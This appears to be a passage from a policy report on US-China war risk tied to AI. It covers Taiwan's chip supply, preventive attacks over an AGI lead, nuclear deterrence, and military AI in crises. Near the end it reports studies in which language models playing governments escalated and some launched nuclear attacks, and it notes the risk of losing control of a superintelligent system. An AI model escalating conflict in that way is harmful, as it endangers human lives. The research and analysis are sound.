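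Two of the five free-play games ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. In most of the others, the players answered each provocation with a slightly larger one, though some found a way to stop. Five games are too few to estimate the real odds of general war, and the players faced none of its consequences. The games also excluded nuclear weapons and assumed that China had already decided to act. They provide better evidence of how much fuel and how many ships Taiwan would need, because those amounts depend less on how people behave.

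China may prefer something short of a blockade. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, pointed out at the launch of the study that a blockade is an act of war under international law, whereas Beijing could present a "quarantine" as domestic law enforcement. He mentioned rules on making or exporting chips as a possible pretext. China could require a Chinese licence for every advanced chip that left Taiwan and stop ships carrying unlicensed chips. Other countries would find it harder to agree on a military response to a customs dispute than to an invasion.

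### The cost to the world economy

The most widely quoted estimates come from Bloomberg Economics. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) reports that in January 2024 Bloomberg put the cost of a blockade at about $5 trillion, or 5% of world output, and the cost of a war at $10 trillion, or 10%. In the blockade scenario, Taiwan is cut off from all trade, and in the war scenario, a Chinese invasion draws the United States into a local conflict. Bloomberg's economists counted lost chips, disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and falling financial markets.

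A war over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output, according to a February 2026 estimate reported by the Insurance Journal (2026). Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* gives the estimated fall in output by country: 40% for Taiwan, 23% for South Korea, 11% for China and 6.6% for the United States.

The 2024 estimate put China's loss at 16.7% and America's at 6.7%. If the change reflects China's growing self-sufficiency, the economic restraint on Beijing has already weakened considerably. But the change may only reflect a different model. A loss of 11% in one year would still be China's worst since the early 1960s.

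The loss of chips could directly explain only part of a 10% fall in world output. Industries that use chips as direct inputs produce 5.6% of that output, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, a reprint of the 2024 analysis. Even if all of them stopped, the rest of the fall would have to come from knock-on effects, shipping, sanctions and financial panic, which are the hardest parts to predict. None of these figures covers more than the first year, and a war of several years would have very different costs from a short one.

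### What the Iran war did to AI supply

The 2026 war in Iran gives some evidence of how fighting reaches the AI supply chain. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. Within days, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, disrupting cloud services in the region. The direct effect on AI worldwide was small because the Gulf's largest AI data centres were still under construction. But the strikes showed that an enemy may treat commercial data centres as targets and that cheap drones can reach them.

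According to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off supplies of oil, gas, fertiliser and industrial chemicals, and led the International Monetary Fund to warn of a possible world recession. Qatar stopped liquefying gas in early March after attacks on its plants. It normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which it separates from natural gas, so much of that supply was lost too. Chip factories use helium to cool silicon discs during production and have no easy substitute.

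Chip production nevertheless held up well. Chip trade boomed in the first half of 2026, which would have been impossible if the helium shortage had closed many factories. Chipmakers had stocks of helium, other countries also produce it, and chip companies can outbid most other buyers. Taiwan had been getting about a third of its natural gas from Qatar and bought replacement cargoes elsewhere.

None of that would help much in a blockade of Taiwan. Taiwan lost one supplier in the Gulf crisis but its ports stayed open, whereas a blockade would keep out fuel from every supplier. Buyers could also find helium elsewhere, but they have no other source of advanced chips on TSMC's scale. The Iran war is therefore reassuring about the loss of a single material, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the factories themselves were lost.

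### Moving production to the United States

TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in March 2025 it raised its planned American investment to $165 billion. It expects Arizona to eventually have about 30% of its capacity for chips at 2 nanometres and below. In October 2025 Nvidia celebrated its first Blackwell wafer from Arizona, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A factory in Arizona does little to protect American AI from a blockade of Taiwan until the United States can also package the chips.

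Many Taiwanese worry that their country will lose American protection once the United States can make its own chips. Pham and Scholten share part of this concern. They see little harm in some TSMC plants abroad, which give the United States a backup source of chips while leaving the supply chain spread among allies. They object to copying the whole supply chain inside the United States, because Washington would have less reason to defend Taiwan.

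There is a good argument, though, for making some of these chips in the United States. A country that would lose nearly all its new AI chips in a blockade is easy to blackmail, and Washington might press Taiwan to give in so that shipments could resume. Some domestic production would let the United States hold out longer and reduce what China could gain by denying chips to American companies. The question has limited practical importance for the next few years, since even a 30% share in Arizona would leave most of the best production in Taiwan.

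American willingness to defend the island also depends on factors other than chips, including the trust of Japan and other allies and the views of whoever is president. Trump and Xi discussed Taiwan when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi said that the American side should "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to the relationship, and Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". That wording is long-standing American policy, and Beijing has pressed for the stronger statement that Washington opposes independence. Xinhua's account does not mention Taiwan's chips, which fits the view that Beijing treats the island mainly as a matter of sovereignty.

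Hours before Xinhua published these remarks, Taiwan's government said that the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). A more concrete worry for Taipei is that the White House has held up a $14 billion package of missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defences that Congress approved in January. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that Trump has described the sale as a possible "negotiating chip" in talks with Beijing.

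## Whether the prospect of an AI lead could provoke an attack

A state might use force because of what its rival's AI could do in a few years' time, even if the two had no quarrel over Taiwan. China might attack American data centres to avoid falling permanently behind, or the United States might attack Chinese ones to keep a lead it already had. Either would be a preventive attack, the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (Strictly speaking, a pre-emptive attack is a strike on an enemy who seems about to strike first, but many writers on AI use the two terms interchangeably.)

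### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War harms both sides, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could both do better by settling on that outcome without fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon built a theory of war around the puzzle of why states fight anyway. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both at least as well off as war would.

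Private information can prevent rivals from reaching a deal that avoids war. Each side knows its own strength better than its rival does, and each has a reason to exaggerate it. AI could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that secret cyberattacks might have compromised one side's systems before a confrontation began. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

Another obstacle remains even if both sides know everything, because nobody can make a state that is growing stronger keep a promise not to exploit its strength later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell, who developed this part of the theory in 2006, showed that a large and rapid shift in power can lead the declining state to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

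### A war over two periods

Let the prize be worth 1 in each of two periods, and let a war in the first period decide who owns it in both. The declining state would win that war with probability 0.6, at a cost of 0.1. Attacking now is worth:

2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

If the declining state waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. By the second period, the declining state's chance of winning a war has fallen by 0.5, to 0.1. War would then be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to it, so the rising state need not offer it anything. Waiting yields at most 1, which is less than attacking now would, so the declining state attacks.

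Both sides would prefer some peaceful deals to war. If fighting also costs the rising state 0.1, war leaves it with 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose it instead gave up the whole prize in the first period and 0.15 of it in the second. The declining state would get 1.15 and the rising state 0.85, so each would do better than in a war. But once the second period arrives, the rising state gains by keeping the 0.15, and the declining state can no longer stop it. Both can foresee this, so the declining state can't rely on the offer.

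| Fall in the chance of winning | Cost of war | Attacking now | Waiting, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Attack |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Wait |

A smaller fall prevents war because the declining state can still defend part of its share later. Its chance of winning in the second period is 0.3, which makes war then worth 0.2 to it, so the rising state has to offer it at least that much. A higher cost of war, such as nuclear weapons might impose, prevents war even if the fall is steep. With these numbers, the declining state attacks only if the fall is more than 0.4 and the cost is less than 0.2.

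How long the loss lasts matters just as much. Suppose the war decides who gets the prize for ten periods instead of two, the chance of winning falls to 0.1 after the first period and stays there, and war costs 0.8. Attacking now is worth 10 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 5.2. Waiting is worth at most 1.1, made up of 1 from the first period and 9 × 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.1 from the other nine. The cost that was high enough to prevent an attack over two periods is now too low. It would have to rise to 5, five times what the prize is worth in a single period. A nuclear war could easily cost that much, but a smaller war might not.

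The example assumes that both governments know all the numbers, care as much about the future as about the present, and can fight only once. It also assumes that the rising state cannot slow its own growth. If it could slow down in a way its rival could check, it would remove the cause of the war. This is why proposals for mutual restraint on AI depend heavily on verification.

The least realistic assumption for AI is that the decline is certain. Suppose instead that the declining state in the first row of the table has only a 50% chance of its prospects falling by 0.5. If they don't fall, war in the second period is still worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Waiting can therefore yield 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is better than attacking. The state should attack only if it is more than 80% sure of the fall, and few people could be that sure about the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

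### Four variables that raise or lower the risk

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Their framework, as Clark (2025) quotes it in *Import AI 430* from the paper's final version, has four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

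The expected shift can vary in size, speed and duration. Burdette and Demelash find the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages that the first country to develop it will keep. Slow adoption would reduce the risk by giving the state behind time to catch up. There are good reasons to expect some delay. A country with a brilliant drone design, for example, would still need a factory to build the drone. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, since the state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and this might sometimes fail.

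An attack also has to work. The growth rates used earlier to convert compute gaps into months, which make training 12 times as effective each year, give a rough idea of what bombing data centres would achieve. A developer that lost half its chips would be set back by:

log 2 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.28 years, or just over three months

This assumes the developer could keep adding chips at the same pace as before, which China probably could not do. At Huawei's 2026 rate of production, replacing half of China's compute would take over a year. That compute is also spread out, so an attacker would have to find and hit many sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, for example, holds only about 4% of it. A delay of a few months would not normally be worth a war, but it might seem so if AI systems were improving so quickly that a few months would decide who came out ahead.

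An attacker would risk retaliation, lost trade and the reaction of allies. The deciding factor is the size of the conflict that would follow. Burdette and Demelash think that leaders might gamble on war if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies determined to destroy them, and believed they could prevent this without starting a general war. The United States and China could make such an attack less tempting by spreading out their data centres, hardening them and building spare ones, so that AGI development did not depend on a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, add that a country should prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. A government that expects to survive its rival's lead has less reason to attack to prevent it.

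The fourth variable is whether leaders expect to end up in conflict with the rival whatever they do. Conflict here means war or a future in which the stronger state makes intolerable demands. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, partly because British leaders came to think they could tolerate American power. Washington and Beijing trust each other much less. Taiwan gives both governments a concrete reason to think war may come anyway. A government that believes this may prefer to fight early.

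From these variables, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they replace "preventive war" in this comparison with "preventive attacks", a broader category that can include strikes too small to count as wars.

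A state that already had AGI might be more likely to attack than the state behind it, even though the state behind has more to fear. The leader would know what the technology could do, so it would be much surer of what it stood to lose. It might also be able to use AGI to attack more easily, for instance through a rival's computer networks. The state behind would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. This reasoning is plausible, but no state has been in either position.

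Clark concludes from the framework that if the danger depends on leaders believing that AGI will transform the balance of power, experts who convince them of this may be making an attack more likely. Keeping governments ignorant would not be much safer, because they would neglect the other risks from AI and might panic when they found out.

### Reasons to expect restraint

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either power would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state for doing something that looks harmless, such as training a computer program.

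The first of these reasons may be weakening, because leaders are taking AI more seriously. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. But a government can take AI seriously without believing that its rival is about to gain permanent military superiority. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

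Countries also have less drastic ways than an attack to deal with a rival's lead. Washington can tighten its export controls, which achieve some of what a preventive attack would without killing anyone. A country that has fallen behind can try to steal the technology. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think spies could make any AI lead short-lived. Force becomes more attractive only when these alternatives stop working or appear too slow.

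Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a counterexample. In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba and risked nuclear war because it would not accept Soviet missiles there. Leaders might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if its AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. However, President Kennedy had aerial photographs of the missiles. A government worried about an intelligence explosion would probably have to rely on leaked test results, electricity use and reports from spies, which leave more room for doubt.

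### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Fearon himself thinks that much of the alarm is misplaced. In a chapter of the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence.

He argues that until nuclear weapons existed, a country had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so its safety depended on the size of its forces and its economy. With nuclear weapons, a weak country can destroy cities without winning a battle first. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If American wealth and thousands of warheads don't make it safe to invade North Korea, he concludes,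 faster economic growth from AGI would not make it safe to invade China.

To escape this, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop them from arriving. Fearon's objection to the first option is that a huge number of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. China had roughly 600 warheads in early 2025. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be:

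0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024, or about 1 in 400

Even if the attacker had a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead, there would be a 45% chance that at least one survived. The attacker would actually have fewer targets, since several warheads can share a missile or storage site, but moving ones would be harder to find.

AI might break the independence assumption, because a cyberattack on the command system could disable every weapon at once or none of them. Fearon proposes disconnecting such systems completely from outside networks. He doubts that a perfect missile defence is possible, and he points out that nuclear weapons don't have to travel on missiles. A desperate state could smuggle small devices into its rival's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. This would restore some deterrence without making the world much safer.

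*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly concludes that even superintelligence would struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed and acted. China would probably have time to respond if AI improved over months or years, but a sudden jump, perhaps from a large breakthrough in methods, could take it by surprise.

Fearon accepts that he has no answer to some abilities AGI might have. If it could brainwash generals or heads of government, he isn't sure what anyone could do, though he also isn't sure that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems. More generally, he argues that people who credit AGI with unlimited powers can't have a useful discussion of policy, because if any threat is possible, the only rational response would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. This is a fair point about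 method, but it does not show that abilities such as brainwashing are impossible.

In a reply to him in the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that whether leaders attack depends on what they believe AGI can do, rather than on what it can really do. A disarming first strike might be technically impossible, but the fear that a rival was close to achieving one could still provoke a preventive attack. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that a state with this fear may feel that it has to strike first.

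Fear alone may not be enough to provoke an attack, however. A country that worries about losing its nuclear deterrent in two years still faces its rival's deterrent today. If China attacked American data centres because it expected superintelligence to disarm it in 2029, it would risk American retaliation now to avoid a danger that might never arrive. Fearon's argument therefore applies to the attacker as well as to the state with AGI. The fear becomes much more dangerous when the country also believes that a small attack would not lead to nuclear retaliation.

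Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger lies in the period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has. She argues that a faster and more open race could be more stable because both sides would understand the risks better. Brundage disagrees, arguing that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Bargaining theory also suggests a problem with Kreps' proposal. Openness can prevent a war that comes from misjudging the other side's strength, but the declining state in the two-period example attacks even though it has full information. If one side really were about to become dominant, showing its rival the evidence would make an attack more likely.

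### The Manhattan trap

Some Americans want a government project to build superintelligence first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for such a project are also reasons not to start it. They accept the supporters' assumptions for the sake of argument.

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. But if Beijing understands it, it will see an American project as a threat to China's survival and will have a strong reason to stop it. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence means, though supporters assume that governments do. The project might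 stay secret, but that is unlikely because it would need huge data centres. Or China might believe that it could win the race itself, which would require a close contest that the United States could lose.

Some analysts expect an attack to be limited. A government that feared both superintelligence and nuclear war might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or conceivably small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. It would be counting on the United States not to start a nuclear war in response. Having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response. Ukraine's drone attack on Russia's strategic bombers in June 2025 offers some support for this view. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although Ukraine had hit part of its nuclear force. But the two countries were already at war, so Russia's leaders had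 much less reason than American leaders would have to see the attack as the start of a new conflict.

An American project that survived this danger would face two more. The United States could lose control of the system, and a technology powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its creators. Even if the United States kept control, the people directing the system would have enormous power at home, possibly too much for democratic checks to contain. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes loss of control more likely because competitors have less time to develop safeguards, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

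They conclude that superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. This differs from the trade game described earlier, in which each government did better by restricting whatever the other did. In that game, breaking a truce alone was worth 5 and keeping it together was worth 3. Suppose that racing alone towards superintelligence is worth only 2, because it invites attack and loss of control, and leave the other payoffs as they were:

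| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the United States puts the chance that China will hold back at *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Holding back is better when *q* is more than 0.5. The numbers are invented, but they show why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification so strongly, since it would make each side more confident that the other was holding back.

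Other recent work supports parts of this conclusion. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analysed a series of formal games and found that accounting for risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) could create conditions for cooperation. These results depend on the assumed payoffs. If racing alone is assumed to be worth 5, the game becomes the trade game again, in which a single round ends with both sides racing.

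The same fear could instead lead governments to take risks with their own AI, according to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. If both governments thought the winner would take everything, each might rush to deploy an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the other could. This seems at least as likely as a bombing raid, because a government can take shortcuts at home without attacking anyone.

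The Manhattan trap argument applies to people who hold both of its assumptions, but many supporters of American leadership in AI do not. If Fearon is right, superintelligence would not bring a decisive military advantage, so China would have less reason to attack and the United States would have less need for a crash project. A government could still want better AI for its economy. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States can keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. But Beijing may not be able to distinguish an effort to keep that lead from a race to superintelligence, because both require the same chips and data centres.

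### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar choice when deciding whether to attack a rival that was trying to build an atomic bomb. Their decisions are the best historical evidence, although there are few cases and none is very similar to AI.

| Target | State that attacked or considered attacking | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | No | No attack; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
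| China, 1963–64 | United States | No | No attack; China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Yes, a small arsenal | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | No | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Probably not | No attack; the two sides made a deal, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | No | Israel destroyed a reactor |
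| Iran, 2025 | Israel and United States | No | They bombed the main nuclear sites |

The states that were attacked had no nuclear weapons and limited means of hitting back. Iraq was busy fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria did not retaliate. The states that escaped attack could have done far more damage. In the late 1940s the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and in 1994 North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul. The damage a state could do in retaliation seems to explain the pattern better than the size of the expected shift in power, because the Soviet and Chinese bombs changed the world far more than a Syrian one would have. This is encouraging for relations between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons.

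American restraint before 1949 also counts against the idea that a state will fight to preserve a monopoly. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and some Americans called for a preventive war, but President Truman did not start one. The comparison with AGI is imperfect because the United States had few bombs at first and didn't expect a Soviet one so soon. A country with an AGI monopoly might have a stronger weapon and clearer warning that a rival was catching up.

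The attacks had mixed results. Israel ended Syria's reactor project in one night. Iraq responded to the loss of Osirak by starting a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In June 2025 Iran answered the American bombing with a limited missile attack on a US base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed, but the 2026 war began eight months later. An attacker can try to keep the first strike small but may not be able to control what follows.

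An attack on a rival's AI programme may look more like sabotage than bombing. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war. A similar attack could corrupt a rival's training runs or damage the cooling in its data centres, and the victim might take months to work out what had happened. Some strategists hope that the threat of such sabotage would deter a race.

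AI differs from a nuclear programme in several ways that matter to an attacker. One is that a trained model, unlike a reactor, is a file that engineers can copy. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary disk drive. Bombing the data centre after training would slow the use of the model and the training of its successor, but copies stored elsewhere could survive.

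A nuclear weapons programme also has recognisable stages. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor before it began operating, partly because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material, so Israel's leaders had a deadline. Nobody knows which training run would produce AGI, and CNAS warns that its arrival may not be a single event and that outsiders may not be able to observe it. A government could therefore attack too late, or attack a system that would never have become dangerous. A data centre that trains frontier models may also support hospital records, banks and online shops, so destroying it would do much wider damage than destroying a reactor.

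AI is easier to stop in one respect, because advanced chips come from very few factories and a country that can't buy replacements would take a long time to rebuild. That applies much more to China than to the United States, at least while Taiwan's factories keep working.

Another RAND paper, summarised in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, also uses the history of nuclear proliferation to judge the risk of attacks on AI programmes. It finds that uncertainty about AGI could encourage or discourage an attack. Leaders who can't tell how powerful AGI will be may fear the worst, but they may also hesitate to take a great risk when they don't know how large or close the danger is. In the two-period example, doubt favours waiting, because the state has to be more than 80% sure of its decline before it attacks. If leaders thought even a small chance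 of total defeat was intolerable, the same doubt would push them towards attacking.

### What players do in simulations

Simulations offer another kind of evidence, since players have to make choices under pressure rather than describe what a rational state would do. In the board game Intelligence Rising, typically four teams play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and other leading actors in the AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the developers' finding that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers have become more concerned about this over time.

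In these games, the players whose states were behind were the ones who attacked, contrary to what Burdette and Demelash would predict. One possible explanation is that players are told transformative AI is real, which removes the doubt that would restrain a real government. Another is that players don't lose their cities if they misjudge the response. The conclusions come from three senior facilitators looking back on 43 games, so they are better evidence that people find the idea of an attack natural than of how often one would happen.

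*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises that come closer to the work of government. Participants face an acute crisis involving advanced AI and work out what it means for the United States, with someone playing the national security adviser. CNAS wants Washington to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. This could show officials how little an attack would achieve, but it could also turn a vague idea into a prepared option. If Beijing heard about the exercise, Chinese planners would have a good reason to disperse their data centres and prepare their own attack.

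## How military AI could make a crisis escalate

A war between the United States and China could begin with an accident, a false alarm or a series of moves that each side considered defensive, even if neither government planned a preventive attack. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Armed forces now use AI at several points where escalation could happen.

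The South China Sea is one likely place for a crisis to start. Chinese vessels confront Philippine ones near a reef called Second Thomas Shoal, and a treaty commits the United States to help defend the Philippines. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider this the most acute current regional dispute that could draw in great powers. For example, a Chinese coast guard ship could sink a Philippine supply boat there, and Washington could respond by sending warships and drones.

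### Intelligence and advice

In a crisis, commanders would first want to know what had happened and what the other side was doing. AI can search satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted messages much faster than analysts can. Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone footage, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Checking each target for one minute would take 200 hours, a full week's work for five people. An army with fewer analysts has to check the targets less carefully or leave some of them alone.

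Faster detection could help in a crisis at sea. Software that detects a fleet loading ammunition gives diplomats extra hours to react, and it can also dispel a false rumour that the fleet has sailed by showing that it is still in port. But a system built to search for threats will also raise more false alarms, such as reporting fishing boats as militia. Someone could also use AI to fake a video of a ship being sunk, and leaders might have to respond to public anger before they knew whether the video was real.

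During a crisis, officers could ask a language model what to do. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The answer might include a way to back down that the staff had overlooked. It might also give tired staff a ready-made plan for an attack, with a confident explanation.

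People often accept a machine's advice without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2003 an American crew operating Patriot air-defence missiles near Iraq shot down a British jet, killing both men aboard, after the system misidentified it as an enemy missile. Telling people about a system's limits may not prevent this bias. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a wargame with 214 national-security experts and told some teams that a new AI weapon's accuracy was high and others that it was low. This made no statistically significant difference to the teams' decisions.

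### Drones, cyberattacks and unclear signals

A government sends forces towards a crisis partly to show what it is willing to risk. An American destroyer with 300 sailors makes a more convincing threat than a drone, because an attack on it would kill people and put Washington under heavy pressure to respond. China might take a fleet of unmanned boats for a bluff and push further than it would against a crewed ship. It might also mistake them for the first wave of an attack.

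Unmanned forces can slow escalation too, because a government can lose them without losing lives. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the 150 deaths he had been told to expect would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Weapons that choose their own targets also make it harder to tell whether an attack was deliberate. Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia computing modules that recognise targets in the last part of the flight. If an American drone with similar software hit a Chinese ship by mistake, Beijing would have to work out whether Washington had ordered the attack, and Washington would deny it either way. If both sides' weapons returned fire automatically, there could be several exchanges of fire before either government could find out whether the first strike was intended.

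Cyber operations are ambiguous because spying on a military network and shutting it down both start with breaking in. A Chinese officer who found American software in a satellite control system during a crisis could not tell whether it was there to spy or to disable the system, and might assume it was meant for an attack. AI helps both sides find software flaws quickly, so an attacker has a reason to use a flaw before the defender finds and fixes it. Defenders can reduce this danger by using the same AI tools to repair their systems in peacetime.

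Hidden abilities also make it harder for two governments to agree on who is stronger. A country can show its missiles in a parade without weakening them, but if it reveals a flaw in a rival's network, the rival will repair it. AI models are hard to count or compare from outside in any case. Take the earlier bargaining example, with a prize worth 1 and a war that costs each side 0.1, but let both governments believe they have a 70% chance of winning. Each will then insist on at least:

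0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

The two demands add up to 1.2, so no division can satisfy both.

### Nuclear warning and command

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, so a president might have ten minutes or less to choose a response. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Software that ruled out false alarms faster would give leaders more time to think. But they could lose that time if they feared that the other side's machines had also become faster and so planned to respond sooner.

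Even a very good system would give mostly false alarms in peacetime. Suppose it detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, only about 1% of its alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, the share of real alarms becomes:

0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.000999) ≈ 50%

An officer should therefore take an alarm much more seriously in a crisis, although the alarm is still about as likely to be false as true. In practice, nobody would know the 99% figure either. No country has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so engineers have to train and test such systems on simulated attacks.

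The usual protection is a second, independent source. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radar did not confirm it. If three independent systems each misread 1% of ambiguous signals, all three will misread the same one only once in a million times:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

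If three military systems use the same AI model, a flaw in that model could cause all three to make the same mistake as often as once in a hundred times. Their agreement would then make the mistake more convincing. Buying the systems from different companies does not solve this if the companies trained them on much the same data.

Haste can also weaken safeguards that work well in peacetime. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles onto alert at a base in Montana. The missiles had no coded locks and only one control centre was working, so a single crew could physically have launched them without permission. A government in a similar hurry might connect an untested AI system to its nuclear forces. Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of any decision to use these weapons, but AI can still influence what those humans see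 and which options they consider. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that AI systems close to nuclear weapons have independent reviews, detailed activity logs and tests of how people work with them. All of this takes time, so governments would have to do it before a crisis.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several research teams have tested how language models behave when they play governments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the early study that drew attention to the problem, used models that are now obsolete. In each game, eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Five models played three scenarios ten times each, for a total of 150 games.

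All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly afterwards. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched nuclear attacks in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. A raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, launched them in about 7% of its actions. Safety training seems to have made a large difference, though the finished GPT-4 still built up its armed forces.

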